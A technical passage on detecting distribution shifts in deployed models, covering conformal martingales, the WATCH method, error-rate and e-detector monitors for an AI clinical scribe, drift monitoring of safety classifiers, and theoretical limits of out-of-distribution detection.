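This guarantee is weaker than Ville's, since a false alarm may be certain to come eventually. A false alarm can also come well before the average run length. When Vovk and colleagues simulated the procedure with c set to a million and no change in the data, the average time to a false alarm was 1.125 million observations, but half of the alarms came before 781,000 and a quarter before 320,000.

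Shiryaev–Roberts is probably the better choice for a hospital that expects to run its scribe for years and where a false alarm only means an afternoon of checking notes. The Ville alarm makes more sense for a short trial, or where a single false alarm would take the system out of use. Vovk and colleagues recommend running both, because the Ville alarm works best early, before the bettor has lost much.

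*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) describes an intermediate method. It also starts a new bettor at every observation, but all the bettors share one unit of wealth, so Ville's inequality still applies. In one experiment, with 8,000 clean photographs followed by a run of corrupted ones, the median detection delay was 51 images, compared with 245 for an earlier martingale. The delay still grows with the logarithm of the time before the shift, which no detector with this kind of guarantee can avoid.

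Ranking each score among all earlier ones can also hide a change, because the new data join the pool that later data are compared with and soon look normal. In some of Vovk and colleagues' experiments, the wealth stopped growing for this reason. A fixed calibration set prevents this, but an unlucky set biases all later p-values in the same direction, so the wealth can grow large even though nothing has changed. Liu and colleagues reduce the payoff of every bet by enough to cover the likely error in the calibration set. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) instead works out the exact distribution of the next rank given the earlier ones, which makes the bets fair again.

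### Weights for covariate shift

A standard conformal martingale tests for any departure from exchangeability, including harmless ones. Prinster and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts sepsis. If its patients become younger, the inputs change, but no alarm is needed because young patients were well represented in the training data and their risk is easier to predict.

WATCH adapts to such covariate shifts by weighting the calibration examples. If f is the old density of the inputs and g the new one, a calibration example with input x gets the weight g(x)/f(x), which measures how much more common such inputs have become. The weighted p-value is the share of the total weight that belongs to examples with scores at least as high as the new example's, again with random tie-breaking.

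Suppose that 10% of a clinic's patients used to be children and now 40% are. A child's record gets a weight of 0.4/0.1 = 4, and an adult's gets 0.6/0.9 = 2/3. Suppose also that 10 of the 100 calibration records are children's, and that 5 children's notes and 5 adults' notes needed at least as many edits as the new note. The ordinary p-value is about 10/100 = 0.10. The weighted one is about (5 × 4 + 5 × 2/3)/100 = 0.23, leaving out the new record's own small contribution. The new note is less surprising once we account for the larger share of children, whose notes needed more editing even before the shift.

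If the right answer for each input has not changed and the weights are correct, each weighted p-value is uniform again. But f and g are unknown, so WATCH trains a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones and derives the weights from its output. An alarm therefore means either that the right answers have changed or that the weights are wrong. The weights may be wrong because the classifier is too simple. In one synthetic test, WATCH raised an alarm when logistic regression estimated the weights but adapted without an alarm when a neural network did. Weights also cannot help when the new inputs resemble nothing in the calibration set, and estimated weights can collapse on a language model's embeddings (the vectors that represent a text).

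A second martingale watches only the inputs, using the distance to the nearest training example as its score. When it reaches a set level, WATCH starts weighting. Prinster and colleagues also use the two monitors together to diagnose a change:

| Monitor on inputs alone | Main monitor, with labels | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Fires | Quiet | Mild covariate shift; the weights have adapted to it |
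| Fires | Fires | Covariate shift too extreme for the weights |
| Quiet | Fires | Concept shift |

The diagnosis is only suggestive. When a scribe moves to spine surgery, the conversations and the standards for a good note change at the same time. Both monitors would fire, and the table's diagnosis would be a change in the inputs alone. If the input monitor doesn't fire, that is weak evidence that the inputs are unchanged, since the monitor may be slow or its distance measure may miss the change.

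*Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives a test that uses some labels from the new department to compare the weighted old scores with the new ones. A clear difference means that more than the inputs changed or that the weights are wrong. Agreement doesn't rule out either problem, because some concept shifts leave the scores unchanged. For example, if a model's predictions used to be too high by some amount and are now too low by the same amount, the absolute errors are identical.

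WATCH's experiments on tabular data used absolute errors. Vovk and colleagues compared absolute and signed errors on a model trained to rate white wines and then given red ones. With a random forest as the model, the Ville alarm came after a median of 70 red wines using signed errors and 222 using absolute errors.

### An assumption missing from the proof

The first four versions of the WATCH paper, which appeared at the peer-reviewed conference ICML in 2025, wrongly stated as a theorem that weighted p-values are independent for any data distribution if the weights are correct. The fifth version adds a condition that Prinster and colleagues call bag sufficiency. Once the unordered collection (the "bag") of past observations is known, their order must not affect the probabilities for the next one. For example, if 5 of the last 20 notes needed heavy editing, that may affect the odds for the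 next note, but it must not matter whether those 5 were the most recent.

Their counterexample has only three observations, each 0 or 1. The first two are fair coin flips. If they differ, the third repeats the second, and if they are equal, the third is another fair flip. Each weighted p-value is exactly uniform when taken alone. But when the second p-value is below 0.5, the third averages 5/12 instead of 1/2. A bettor who bets on a small third p-value only in those cases multiplies the wealth by

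3/2 − 5/12 = 13/12

on average, a gain of 8.3% although the null hypothesis is true. Ville's inequality then no longer applies. The proof breaks where we set the last observation aside and assume that the others are still in random order. Here the third observation gives away the order of the first two whenever they differ.

WATCH tests a covariate-shift hypothesis that assumes independent observations. Bag sufficiency therefore holds automatically, and Prinster and colleagues conclude that their practical claims stand. Hospital data could easily violate independence, though, because neighbouring records tend to be more alike than distant ones. *The Premise Is the Problem* describes a related failure in forecasting, where the monitored scores are dependent because the forecast errors are, and a model that keeps adapting can make this worse.

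The fifth version also states that the running system doesn't quite match the theorem. Once WATCH starts weighting, it keeps its calibration set fixed, so the p-values share data and may be dependent. Strictly, the theorem then covers only the first observation after weighting begins. Extending it to later observations requires either drawing a fresh calibration set for each one or assuming that the calibration scores match the true distribution exactly. The software also deliberately uses a p-value that is too small when a new input is so unfamiliar that the model's prediction would have to include every possible answer. This speeds up the alarm and seems sensible for safety, but the false-alarm bound doesn't cover it.

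Peer reviewers missed the false theorem, and the experiments did not expose it because they were all run in a setting where its conclusion could hold. Prinster and colleagues found the error when they used an AI model, Claude Opus 5, to review the theory for the fifth version. A developer who relies on a published proof should cite the exact version and check every assumption against the data and software they will use. For WATCH, correcting the theorem is not enough, because the theorem and the code still differ on whether the calibration set is fixed.

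### Experiments with WATCH

Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH on three tabular datasets: a survey of medical spending (MEPS, about 33,000 people), bike rentals (about 17,000 records) and superconducting materials (about 21,000). They used a third of each dataset for training and a third for calibration, and repeated every experiment with 200 random seeds.

In the benign test on MEPS, the people in the stream were younger and better educated after the 500th observation. The model gave prediction intervals meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time. After the shift, the unweighted intervals contained it more than 90% of the time, and the standard martingale still raised an alarm. This can happen because the martingale also grows when errors are smaller than usual. WATCH narrowed its intervals, kept their coverage at 90%, and raised no alarm.

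For a harmful concept shift, Prinster and colleagues distorted the right answers as a function of some inputs, starting 100 observations into the stream. They compared WATCH with tests that Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) had proposed in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. Here these tests tracked miscoverage, meaning how often the right answer falls outside the interval. The average delays, in labelled observations, were:

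| Method | MEPS | Bike rentals | Superconductors |
|---|---|---|---|
| *At most a 1% chance of any false alarm* | | | |
| WATCH | 116 | 190 | 173 |
| Standard martingale | 115 | 192 | 170 |
| Sequential test on miscoverage | 537 | 603 | 803 |
| *Average run length of 20,000* | | | |
| WATCH with Shiryaev–Roberts | 102 | 156 | 143 |
| Change detector on miscoverage | 111 | 154 | 193 |

The miscoverage figures are for weighted intervals. With unweighted ones, the sequential test took between 475 and 813 observations.

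WATCH raised alarms about three to five times faster than the sequential test, but so did the standard martingale, so the weights reduce needless alarms without speeding up detection. The martingales are probably faster partly because they use the rank of every error, while the sequential test only records whether the answer fell inside the interval. When the methods are compared by average run length, the advantage mostly disappears, and on bike rentals WATCH and the sequential test are level. WATCH still takes under a second to run per stream, compared with 82 to 216 seconds for the sequential test.

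In the image tests, the streams contained photographs or handwritten digits corrupted in ways such as excess brightness. WATCH raised no alarm at a mild brightening of CIFAR-10 photographs that set off the standard martingale, but it did raise one when the brightening was severe and affected 70% of the images. Across all types of corruption, the average number of unnecessary alarms fell from 34.3 to 12.2 on mildly corrupted photographs and from 25.4 to 7.3 on digits. At the highest severity, the average delay before an alarm on photographs fell from 170 to 130 images. The comparison somewhat favours WATCH, because Prinster and colleagues mixed corrupted test images into its validation data to get better weights. On the digits and the mildly corrupted photographs, WATCH also failed to raise a needed alarm slightly more often than the standard martingale.

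All the monitored models were small neural networks with fewer than a million parameters, and the shifts were artificial, so it is hard to know how the delays would carry over to a language model that writes clinical notes. The delays are also measured in labelled observations, which may be scarce. If a hospital has a specialist check five notes a day, 116 observations take more than 23 working days.

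### Monitoring the error rate itself

Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that a monitor should ignore benign shifts and raise an alarm only when the model has become worse. The developer chooses a loss, such as 1 for a note with a serious error and 0 otherwise, and a tolerance. The monitor computes an upper confidence bound on the loss rate in the original conditions. After every new label it also computes a lower confidence bound on the average loss rate since deployment, using a method that keeps all these lower bounds valid at once. It raises an alarm when

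lower bound since deployment > upper bound in original conditions + tolerance.

If the true average never exceeds the original rate by more than the tolerance, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most δ, the sum of the two bounds' error probabilities. The proof assumes a bounded loss and independent observations, but not exchangeability, so the deployed data may drift in any way provided the errors stay within the limit.

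An average error rate since deployment can hide a recent decline in performance. Suppose 4% of notes had serious errors in testing and the tolerance is 5 percentage points. The scribe writes 1,000 notes at the old error rate, and then the rate jumps to 20%. The true average passes 9% only after another 455 notes, and the monitor needs still more data before it can raise an alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore also describe a version that starts a new test at every time step, which controls average run length instead. For another detector of this kind, *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the expected delay depends inversely on how much the error rate has risen, so more harmful changes are detected sooner on average.

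These monitors need labels too, but the method in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) needs fewer. A second model labels the unreviewed data, and a few true labels correct its bias. Suppose the second model finds serious errors in 5% of the unreviewed notes. Among the reviewed notes, it finds errors in 3%, but clinicians find them in 7%. The estimated error rate is then 5% + (7% − 3%) = 9%. This estimate is right on average however bad the second model is, so the false-alarm guarantee doesn't depend on that model's quality. But the reviewed notes must be a random sample. If clinicians only review notes that look suspicious, the correction will be wrong.

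Zhang and colleagues tested this on a small language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, that answered exam and common-sense questions. Each time step had one question with a true label and 15 without. Questions that the model could not answer began to arrive at step 200, and its true average error rate passed the limit at step 280. The new monitor raised the alarm at about step 500, and a monitor that used only the true labels raised it at about step 530. With GPT-4.1 as the labelling model, the alarm came at about step 450. These gains are modest. The experiments also allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, compared with 1% in the WATCH experiments.

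Detecting a higher error rate is different from detecting new data. An error-rate monitor with a suitable loss would not raise an alarm for unfamiliar patients whose notes are as good as before. It would eventually detect a new insurance rule that makes the usual notes inadequate, but only after bad notes have been written and labelled. A monitor on the inputs needs no labels and may react within the first few dozen unfamiliar patients. In Vovk and colleagues' wine experiment, the quickest score had a median delay of 29 wines. It measured only how far each wine was from the training data, so it would have been just as quick if the model had rated red wines perfectly.

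## Monitoring text from deployed language models: clinical notes and safety filters

The WATCH monitors need a nonconformity score that the developer chooses before monitoring begins. This is hard for clinical notes, which can change in more ways than anyone could list beforehand. They may become longer, leave out medications or follow a new template. A score designed for one change detects it quickly but can miss others, while a general measure of how unusual a note is covers more changes but detects each one slowly. Zhou and colleagues built a detector that learns from the stream what to look for, and tested it on notes drafted by an AI scribe at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF).

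### Betting on a guess about the change

Before each new note arrives, the detector chooses a function f that gives every note a score between 0 and 1. It tries to find a function that scores notes higher after the change than before. The function could be the answer to a yes/no question, such as whether the note includes a family history. A bettor then stakes money on the new note getting a high score, and the return on the bet is

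r = f(new note) − average of f over notes from before the change.

Each note multiplies the bettor's wealth by 1 + λr, where λ sets the size of the bet (0.5 in the experiments). If nothing has changed, r averages zero for any f the bettor chose using earlier notes, so the bettor cannot expect to gain.

As in the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, a new bettor with one unit of wealth joins at every note. Their combined wealth M starts at zero and follows the rule

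Mₜ = (1 + Mₜ₋₁)(1 + λrₜ).

Suppose the average score before a change was 0.4 and each note after it scores 0.9. Each return is then 0.5, and each note multiplies the wealth by 1.25. If the combined wealth starts at zero, it passes 300 after 19 notes.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, gave such processes their name and general theory. An e-detector is a non-negative quantity M, computed from the data so far, that satisfies

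E[M at time τ] ≤ E[τ]

whenever nothing has changed, for every rule that picks a stopping time τ without looking ahead. The bettors' combined wealth is one example. If the alarm sounds when M reaches 1/α, then

1/α ≤ E[M at the alarm] ≤ E[time of the alarm].

As with Shiryaev–Roberts, the average run length is therefore at least 1/α. The largest single bettor's wealth is also an e-detector, since it never exceeds the sum. These results hold exactly for finite data, but they require the bets to be fair.

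### Learning what to look for

Zhou and colleagues' detector first collects notes to learn from (75 in the UCSF experiment, 30 in the others) without placing any bets. As the stream continues, it repeatedly represents each past note as a list of numbers, finds the point in the stream where the notes before and after differ most, and trains a classifier to tell the later notes from the earlier ones. The classifier's output becomes the next f.

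If nothing has changed, the split is arbitrary and the classifier has learned only noise. This doesn't produce false evidence, because the bet is on a note the classifier has not seen. After a real change, the classifier improves as more changed notes arrive, and the bets start to win.

The detectors differ mainly in how they represent a note. One uses embeddings, and another uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses an embedding through a few active features out of 32. A third, which Zhou and colleagues call the LLM-concept detector, uses the language model GPT-4.1 mini to list key phrases from each note. Clustering software groups the phrases into topics and finds those that have become more or less common. The language model then turns these topics into yes/no questions and answers them for every note. The advantage of this detector is that a person can read the questions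 after an alarm. An ensemble averages the combined wealth of the embedding and LLM-concept detectors, and this average is itself an e-detector.

### Why the guarantee becomes asymptotic

The true average of f before the change is unknown, so the detector estimates it from a calibration set of m notes. Error in this estimate makes the bets slightly unfair. Suppose that half of all ordinary notes include a family history, but only 12 of 30 calibration notes do. A note with a family history then multiplies the wealth by 1.3, and a note without one multiplies it by 0.8. One of each multiplies it by 1.04, so if a bettor keeps betting on family histories, the wealth slowly grows even though nothing has changed. A calibration set of 30 notes contains 12 or fewer with a family history about 18% of the time.

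Zhou and colleagues prove that the average run length is at least 1/α in the limit as m grows. The proof bounds the bettors' unfair gain by the product of a constant, the time to the alarm, and the largest estimation error for any f they use. This error shrinks to zero if the calibration notes are independent draws from the pre-change distribution and the family of possible functions is not too rich. The bettors must also choose f without seeing the calibration set or their own returns, because otherwise they could learn which questions the calibration set gets wrong and bet on those.

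The guarantee holds only in the limit, not for any particular m, so the case for using 30 calibration notes rests on simulation. Zhou and colleagues ran 2,000 streams without a change for each setting, with between 10 and 1,000 calibration examples. The average run length was above its target in every setting except with 10 examples and a target of 10,000.

These simulations used data with at most five dimensions, whereas the text embeddings have 384. Each stream also had its own calibration set, so averaging across streams could hide early alarms caused by an unlucky set. At a target of 300, however, alarm times with 30 examples varied about as much as those of a detector given the true average, so unlucky sets do not seem to be a large problem in that case.

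### Reviews, birds and clinical notes

The experiments compared these adaptive detectors with fixed ones on three kinds of data, each with 30 calibration items:

| Data | Change | Share of items before → after | Fastest adaptive detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | More reviews mention ambiance | 0.52 → 0.88 | LLM-concept, then ensemble |
| Bird photographs | More birds have yellow bills | 0.17 → 0.64 | Ensemble, then LLM-concept |
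| Bird photographs | More birds have white crowns | 0.30 → 0.95 | Ensemble, then LLM-concept |
| UCSF clinical notes | The vendor updated the scribe's model | Not known | Ensemble and embedding |

On the reviews, the LLM-concept detector found the right question, which was whether the review mentions the restaurant's atmosphere. It was only slightly slower than an "oracle" that knew the true direction of the change in the embeddings. A fixed monitor built from a written description of the change was surprisingly slow, so knowing what will change is evidently not enough if the developer cannot express it well in the embedding space.

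Zhou and colleagues measured the delay from the change to the alarm. If a detector missed the change, they recorded the delay as the number of items left in the stream after the change, which was 300 for reviews and birds and 150 for clinical notes. The average delays therefore understate how long a slow detector would take on a longer stream, and they do not give a detection rate.

The UCSF data came from the rheumatology department, whose scribe vendor updated its model on 25 February 2026. The data consisted of 300 notes from the 60 days before the update and 190 from the 60 days after. The detector took as input only the differences between the AI's draft of the section on the patient's current illness and the version the clinician signed.

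All the adaptive detectors were substantially faster than the fixed ones. The embedding detector beat the LLM-concept detector, probably because the update changed the whole structure of the drafts and made them more concise, and four yes/no questions cover only part of such a broad change. The questions still helped identify what had changed. Across 18 streams, the LLM-concept detector ended with 72 questions, 46 of them about content that did not belong in the note. On average, the share of notes with a "yes" to these 46 fell from 79% to 60%. Rheumatologists also reported that the new drafts were better structured and contained less unnecessary information.

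So the detector raised an alarm about what was mostly an improvement. Fewer edits could also mean that clinicians had begun to trust the drafts too much, which Zhou and colleagues list as another possible cause of such shifts, and the edits alone can't show which happened. There was also some evidence against an improvement, since questions about clinical corrections got a "yes" slightly more often after the update (61% of notes, up from 56%).

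The experiment was easier than real monitoring because Zhou and colleagues built each stream by drawing notes at random from the "before" pool and then from the "after" pool. This removed any resemblance between neighbouring notes and any gradual trend within the 60 days. They checked false alarms on streams of reviews and birds but not on the clinical notes, and they did not check the LLM-concept detector's false alarms on any data. They argue that this detector's guarantee follows from the same proof, because the language model picks features using only past notes. That seems right as long as the language model answers consistently over time.

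### Safety filters

A safety classifier scores prompts for harmfulness so that a service can block the dangerous ones. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested a simpler monitor on four such classifiers. DeBERTa and Text-Moderation are small models with 86 million parameters each, while Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma are language models with eight and nine billion. The study is a preprint by a single author. Its current version makes nineteen corrections to the previous one, including two bug fixes in the detector code, but rerunning the main experiment barely changed the results.

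The monitor runs a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on a sliding window, comparing the most recent 100 or 200 harmfulness scores with the same number from the start of the stream. For every possible score, it computes the share of values at or below that score in each group, and it raises an alarm if the largest gap between the two shares exceeds a threshold.

No theorem bounds how often this repeated test raises a false alarm. Leong set the threshold by simulation, running 50 streams of harmless prompts through the monitor and recording the largest gap in each. The threshold was the 97th percentile of these 50 values, which is imprecise because it depends almost entirely on the top two. It also applies only to streams of the same length and kind as those simulated.

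Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from one of five other collections: paraphrases of harmful prompts, prompts in Singlish, harmful passages inside long texts, known jailbreaks, and prompts with suffixes optimised to fool a classifier. Combining four classifiers, the five collections, two window sizes and 20 random seeds gave 800 test cells.

Leong counted a detection only if the alarm came after the shift and a matching stream without a shift raised no alarm. By this measure the monitor succeeded in 86.8% of the 800 cells. It eventually raised an alarm in every cell, so the failures were false alarms, not misses. The false-alarm rate on the control streams ranged from 2.0% for Text-Moderation to 9.5% for DeBERTa, but the controls shared prompts with the simulations used to set the thresholds, so these figures are not an independent check.

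With the shorter window, the monitor took a mean of 39.7 prompts to detect a shift, counting only successful detections. The delay depended on the combination of classifier and shift. With Llama Guard, the monitor took 94 prompts to detect Singlish and 28 to detect the optimised suffixes, while with DeBERTa it took 32 and 37, so the delay measured on one classifier is a poor guide to the delay on another.

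The shifts were artificial and much larger than most that a service would meet. Nearly all the prompts before the shift were harmless, and nearly all those after it came from harmful collections. The monitor could therefore succeed by detecting the increase in harmful prompts, which does not show that it would detect a loss of accuracy. Some texts also did not match their labels. Leong cut every text to 1,000 characters, which left 200 of the 300 long texts with no harmful passage, and some of the "paraphrases" were refusals from the model that was supposed to write them.

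In a simulation, the monitor detected the shift in 80% of streams only when at least 20% of prompts changed. A cumulative-sum detector, which adds up small deviations over time, reached the same detection rate when 4% changed, but took about 930 prompts to detect the shift.

Leong then replaced the uniform harmless prompts with a mixture of general questions, code, creative writing and long conversations. With DeBERTa as the classifier, the sliding-window monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold on the mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%. For the cumulative-sum detector, one run on the mixture gave a false-alarm rate near 100% and another left it almost unchanged at 6.6%, a conflict Leong did not resolve. A developer who calibrates on uniform prompts could therefore get several times the expected number of false alarms from ordinary users.

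### Weights that stopped working

After an alarm, the safety filter should defer more often. Leong tested a method that uses conformal prediction sets, which list each label (harmless or harmful) that the calibration data do not rule out. The system abstains if the set contains both labels or neither. The sets should include the right label for 90% of prompts, but after the switch to paraphrased harmful prompts, Llama Guard's sets included it for only 17.5%.

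Leong then weighted the calibration examples much as WATCH does, using a classifier that distinguishes old prompts from new ones. For three of the four safety classifiers, this step failed without an error message. The embeddings had 768 to 4,096 dimensions and there were only a few hundred examples, so the weighting classifier could separate old from new perfectly. It classified every calibration prompt as old with certainty, and every weight fell to the minimum the software allowed. Because the weights were all equal, using them was equivalent to using no weights, and for Llama Guard the share of paraphrases whose sets included the right label rose only to 19%.

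A common diagnostic, the effective sample size, measures how evenly the weights are spread. Here it was 300 out of 300, which was the sign of failure, although a value close to the full calibration set usually looks reassuring. Leong also trained the weighting classifier to separate two groups drawn at random from the same Text-Moderation data. It was 94% accurate on its training examples but had an AUROC of 0.53 on new ones, barely better than chance. It had memorised the training examples, since there was no difference between the groups to learn.

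Compressing the embeddings to 32 dimensions made the weights vary again. On known jailbreaks, Llama Guard's coverage (the share of prompts whose sets include the right label) rose from 55.5% to 88.5%, and ShieldGemma's from 69% to 89.5%. These gains are hard to interpret because the calibration prompts were all harmless and the new ones were all harmful. Coverage can also rise because the sets become larger and the system abstains more, and Leong did not measure how often it abstained.

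### Live traffic without a stable baseline

In both studies, by design, nothing changed until one known moment. The average-run-length guarantee applies to the same situation, where observations are independent and come from one distribution. Live traffic differs in several ways, each of which can cause alarms that the guarantee does not cover.

The first assumption to fail is that notes are independent. Suppose two clinicians write equal numbers of a clinic's notes, and one always includes a family history while the other never does, so half of all notes contain one. On a day when the first clinician works alone, a detector that bets on each note containing a family history multiplies its wealth by 1.25 with each note. Starting from 1, its wealth passes 300 after 26 notes, although the clinic's overall mix of notes has not changed. An adaptive detector is probably more vulnerable to this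 than a fixed one, because it searches for whatever recent notes have in common.

Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that such dependence is normal for deployed language models. Users adapt to earlier answers, tool results enter later prompts, and retrieval sources change. A clinician who finds that the scribe garbles drug names may start to spell them out, so the model's past output alters its future input. Xie proposes looking for a change in how each score depends on the past, instead of a change in the scores' overall distribution. In the two-clinician example, a run of similar notes from the same person would then count as normal. But the developer has to model this normal dependence, and the false-alarm guarantee depends on how accurate that dependence model is.

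The language model behind a product can also change without notice. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 model endpoints (network addresses where providers serve models). They recorded the probabilities each model assigned to the possible first words of its response, because these probabilities shift slightly after even one step of further training. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes occur at random at this average rate, an endpoint has about a 58% chance of at least one change in a year.

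The rate of detected changes ranged from 2.2 a year at Fireworks to none in nearly seven endpoint-years at OpenAI. No provider confirmed a specific change, though one said it makes changes regularly. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware, and many of the changes may have had no practical effect. It also requires an endpoint that returns probabilities, which only 23% of those on one large gateway did. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a test, applied to 131 endpoints, that needs only the model's ordinary output.

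The monitor should detect an unannounced change to a hospital's scribe, but an unannounced change to the language model inside the monitor could cause false alarms. If GPT-4.1 mini started to answer the yes/no questions differently, new notes would seem to differ from the calibration notes, which the old version scored. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this would break the false-alarm guarantee. They used the model through Microsoft's Azure service, where Chauvin and colleagues had flagged two changes in 1.6 endpoint-years. A developer could reduce this risk by running a fixed open-weight model on local hardware, or by regularly re-scoring the calibration notes.

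A model's performance may vary over time even if nobody updates it. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) gave one fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for about three months. They attribute about 20% of the variance in its average score to daily and weekly cycles, perhaps because providers take shortcuts that lower quality when servers are busy. Chauvin and colleagues found no change in the same version over those months, but they compared one 24-hour window with the next, which would average out a daily cycle.

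The evidence for the cycles is not strong. It comes from one problem, and there was no peak at exactly 24 hours. Tschisgale and Wulff found six frequencies above the 95% significance threshold, but their analysis covered nearly 90, so four or five would exceed it by chance if the threshold applied to each separately.

There is better evidence that what users send varies. In *It's About Time*, Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's Copilot. Health was the main topic on phones at every hour. On desktop computers, work and technical questions dominated during business hours (GeekWire, 2025). A monitor calibrated on weekday desktop traffic could therefore raise an alarm every weekend.

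Slower changes also occur. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) found that writing tasks often made up a third to a half of monthly conversations in 2023 and early 2024, but that conversational and personal topics became much more prominent in 2025. In another large collection of chatbot conversations, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found a jump after September 2024 in conversations that began with the same 500 characters as at least 99 others. These probably came from software rather than people typing, and such near-copies are far from independent.

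If the baseline is always moving, the hypothesis that nothing has changed is false from the start. An alarm on a Saturday is then statistically correct, since the traffic is different, but it is still a nuisance to whoever has to investigate it. The guarantee doesn't limit the number of such alarms.

The assumption of a single change matters more for detection. A short disturbance may end before the wealth reaches the threshold, and a second change can cause errors in a classifier that assumes one split between old and new. Gradual changes take longer to detect. In Leong's tests, the sliding-window monitor on DeBERTa took about 28 steps to raise an alarm after an abrupt change, 94 when paraphrased prompts were phased in over 50 steps, and 210 when they were phased in over 200. In the 200-step case, it also missed the change in one stream in ten.

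Developers can calibrate on traffic from all hours and user groups, which worked in Leong's mixed-traffic test, but a broader baseline makes it harder to notice a change that resembles something already in it. Leong also recommends updating the reference data regularly so that harmless trends do not build up into alarms. But a monitor that keeps adjusting to recent traffic can also adjust to a slow decline in quality. A hospital that recalibrates its monitor every month should therefore keep a fixed set of old notes for comparison and have clinicians check the quality of new calibration notes before using them as the baseline.

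## What no detector can guarantee

Better scores and more calibration data would fix many of the failures described so far. But some limits on misses and delay would remain however good the detector was, because they depend on what it can observe. This is why the proofs in earlier sections bound false alarms, while detection is tested by experiment.

### The total-variation bound

Let P be the distribution of familiar inputs, Q a new distribution, and F the set of inputs that a detector flags. The false-alarm rate is then P(F) and the detection rate is Q(F). No event's probability differs between P and Q by more than their total variation distance, TV(P, Q). Since "the input is in F" is an event, every detector with a false-alarm rate of at most α satisfies

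Q(F) ≤ P(F) + TV(P, Q) ≤ α + TV(P, Q).

If the share of children at the clinic rises from 10% to 40% and nothing else changes, the total variation distance is 0.3. A detector that flags every child has a false-alarm rate of 10% and a detection rate of 40%, the most the bound allows. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the bound allows 35%, but the best possible detector flags half the children at random and detects only 20%. No score can do better, because a child's consultation looks the same before and after the change.

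More observations help. If the detector checks 20 consultations at a time and flags the batch when five or more involve children, its false-alarm rate is 4.3% and its detection rate is 94.9%. This is possible because the distributions of whole batches are much farther apart than those of single consultations.

But a large distance does not ensure detection. The familiar and unfamiliar banking requests in *SCOPE* were of different types, so the distance was probably close to 1, yet most scores missed the great majority of the unfamiliar requests. A better score could have detected more of them.

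Every useful detector also leaves some inputs unflagged, and there is always some distribution made up entirely of such inputs. Suppose a fault in the scribe's recording software plays back the same ordinary consultation for every patient. If the detector scores each transcript separately and does not flag this one, it will never raise an alarm, even though nearly every note is now wrong. The new distribution puts all its probability on one transcript, so its distance from the old distribution is close to 1, but the detection rate is zero.

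A developer who anticipates a fault that repeats transcripts can add a check for repeats. The improved detector still accepts some sequences of transcripts, and another fault could produce only those. To prove that a useful detector flags whatever is unfamiliar, a developer therefore has to assume something about the unfamiliar inputs it will receive.

### Learning from familiar data alone

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) works out when a detector trained on enough familiar data will come close to the best one possible. In the paper's setting, a learning algorithm A receives a sample S of n familiar examples and picks a classifier h from a fixed class. The classifier sorts familiar inputs into their known categories and flags the rest. Its risk R(h) is its average loss on inputs after deployment, an unknown share π of which are unfamiliar.

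Out-of-distribution detection is learnable if some algorithm satisfies

E[R(A(S)) − lowest risk in the class] ≤ ε(n), where ε(n) → 0 as n grows,

for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions that the developer considers possible. The same ε(n) must work for all of them. Ordinary supervised learning has a similar definition, but there the training data come from the distribution on which the classifier will be judged. Here the algorithm never sees an unfamiliar example.

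Fang and colleagues prove that learning requires the following condition for every share π:

lowest R(h) = (1 − π) × lowest R_in(h) + π × lowest R_out(h),

where R_in is the risk on familiar inputs and R_out the risk on unfamiliar ones. The equation holds when a single classifier can come as close as we like to the best on familiar inputs and the best on unfamiliar inputs. The condition is necessary because the training data contain no information about π. The algorithm has to return the same classifier whether unfamiliar inputs are rare or common, so that classifier must do well on both kinds.

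The condition fails if the same input can come from either distribution. The proof uses an extreme case, which we can put in terms of the scribe:

1. Suppose that every consultation, in primary care and in spine surgery, is the same conversation about back pain. Primary care is familiar and spine surgery is not.
2. A classifier that accepts the conversation makes no errors on primary care, and one that flags it makes no errors on spine surgery. Both of the lowest risks on the right-hand side are therefore zero.
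3. Any single classifier must either accept the conversation or flag it, so it is always wrong about one department. The left-hand side is above zero, and the condition fails.

If 10% of consultations come from spine surgery, the best rule is to accept them all, which has an error rate of 10%. If 90% do, the best rule is to flag them all, which also has an error rate of 10%. The training data are identical in the two cases, and any rule, even a random one, has an error rate at least 40 percentage points above the best in at least one of them.

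Real overlap is less extreme, but Fang and colleagues prove that any overlap makes learning impossible in this sense for neural-network detectors with a single familiar category. Primary care and spine surgery surely share some possible conversations, so the result applies to the running example.

Detection can still fail when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. Suppose a detector accepts every drug dose between a lower and an upper limit. If the familiar doses are 10 mg and 30 mg and the unfamiliar dose is 20 mg, the limits can be set to accept both familiar doses or to reject the unfamiliar one, but not to do both. Fang and colleagues show that the same problem arises for any class of detectors with limited flexibility (technically, finite VC dimension) if every input is flagged by at least one detector in the class and some detectors in the class accept infinitely many inputs.

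They also find conditions under which learning is possible:

- **Finitely many possible inputs.** If familiar and unfamiliar inputs never coincide, a large enough neural network can learn to separate them exactly when the set of possible inputs is finite.
- **Finitely many familiar distributions.** Learning is possible exactly when, for each familiar distribution, one classifier is nearly the best both for it and for every unfamiliar distribution that might accompany it.
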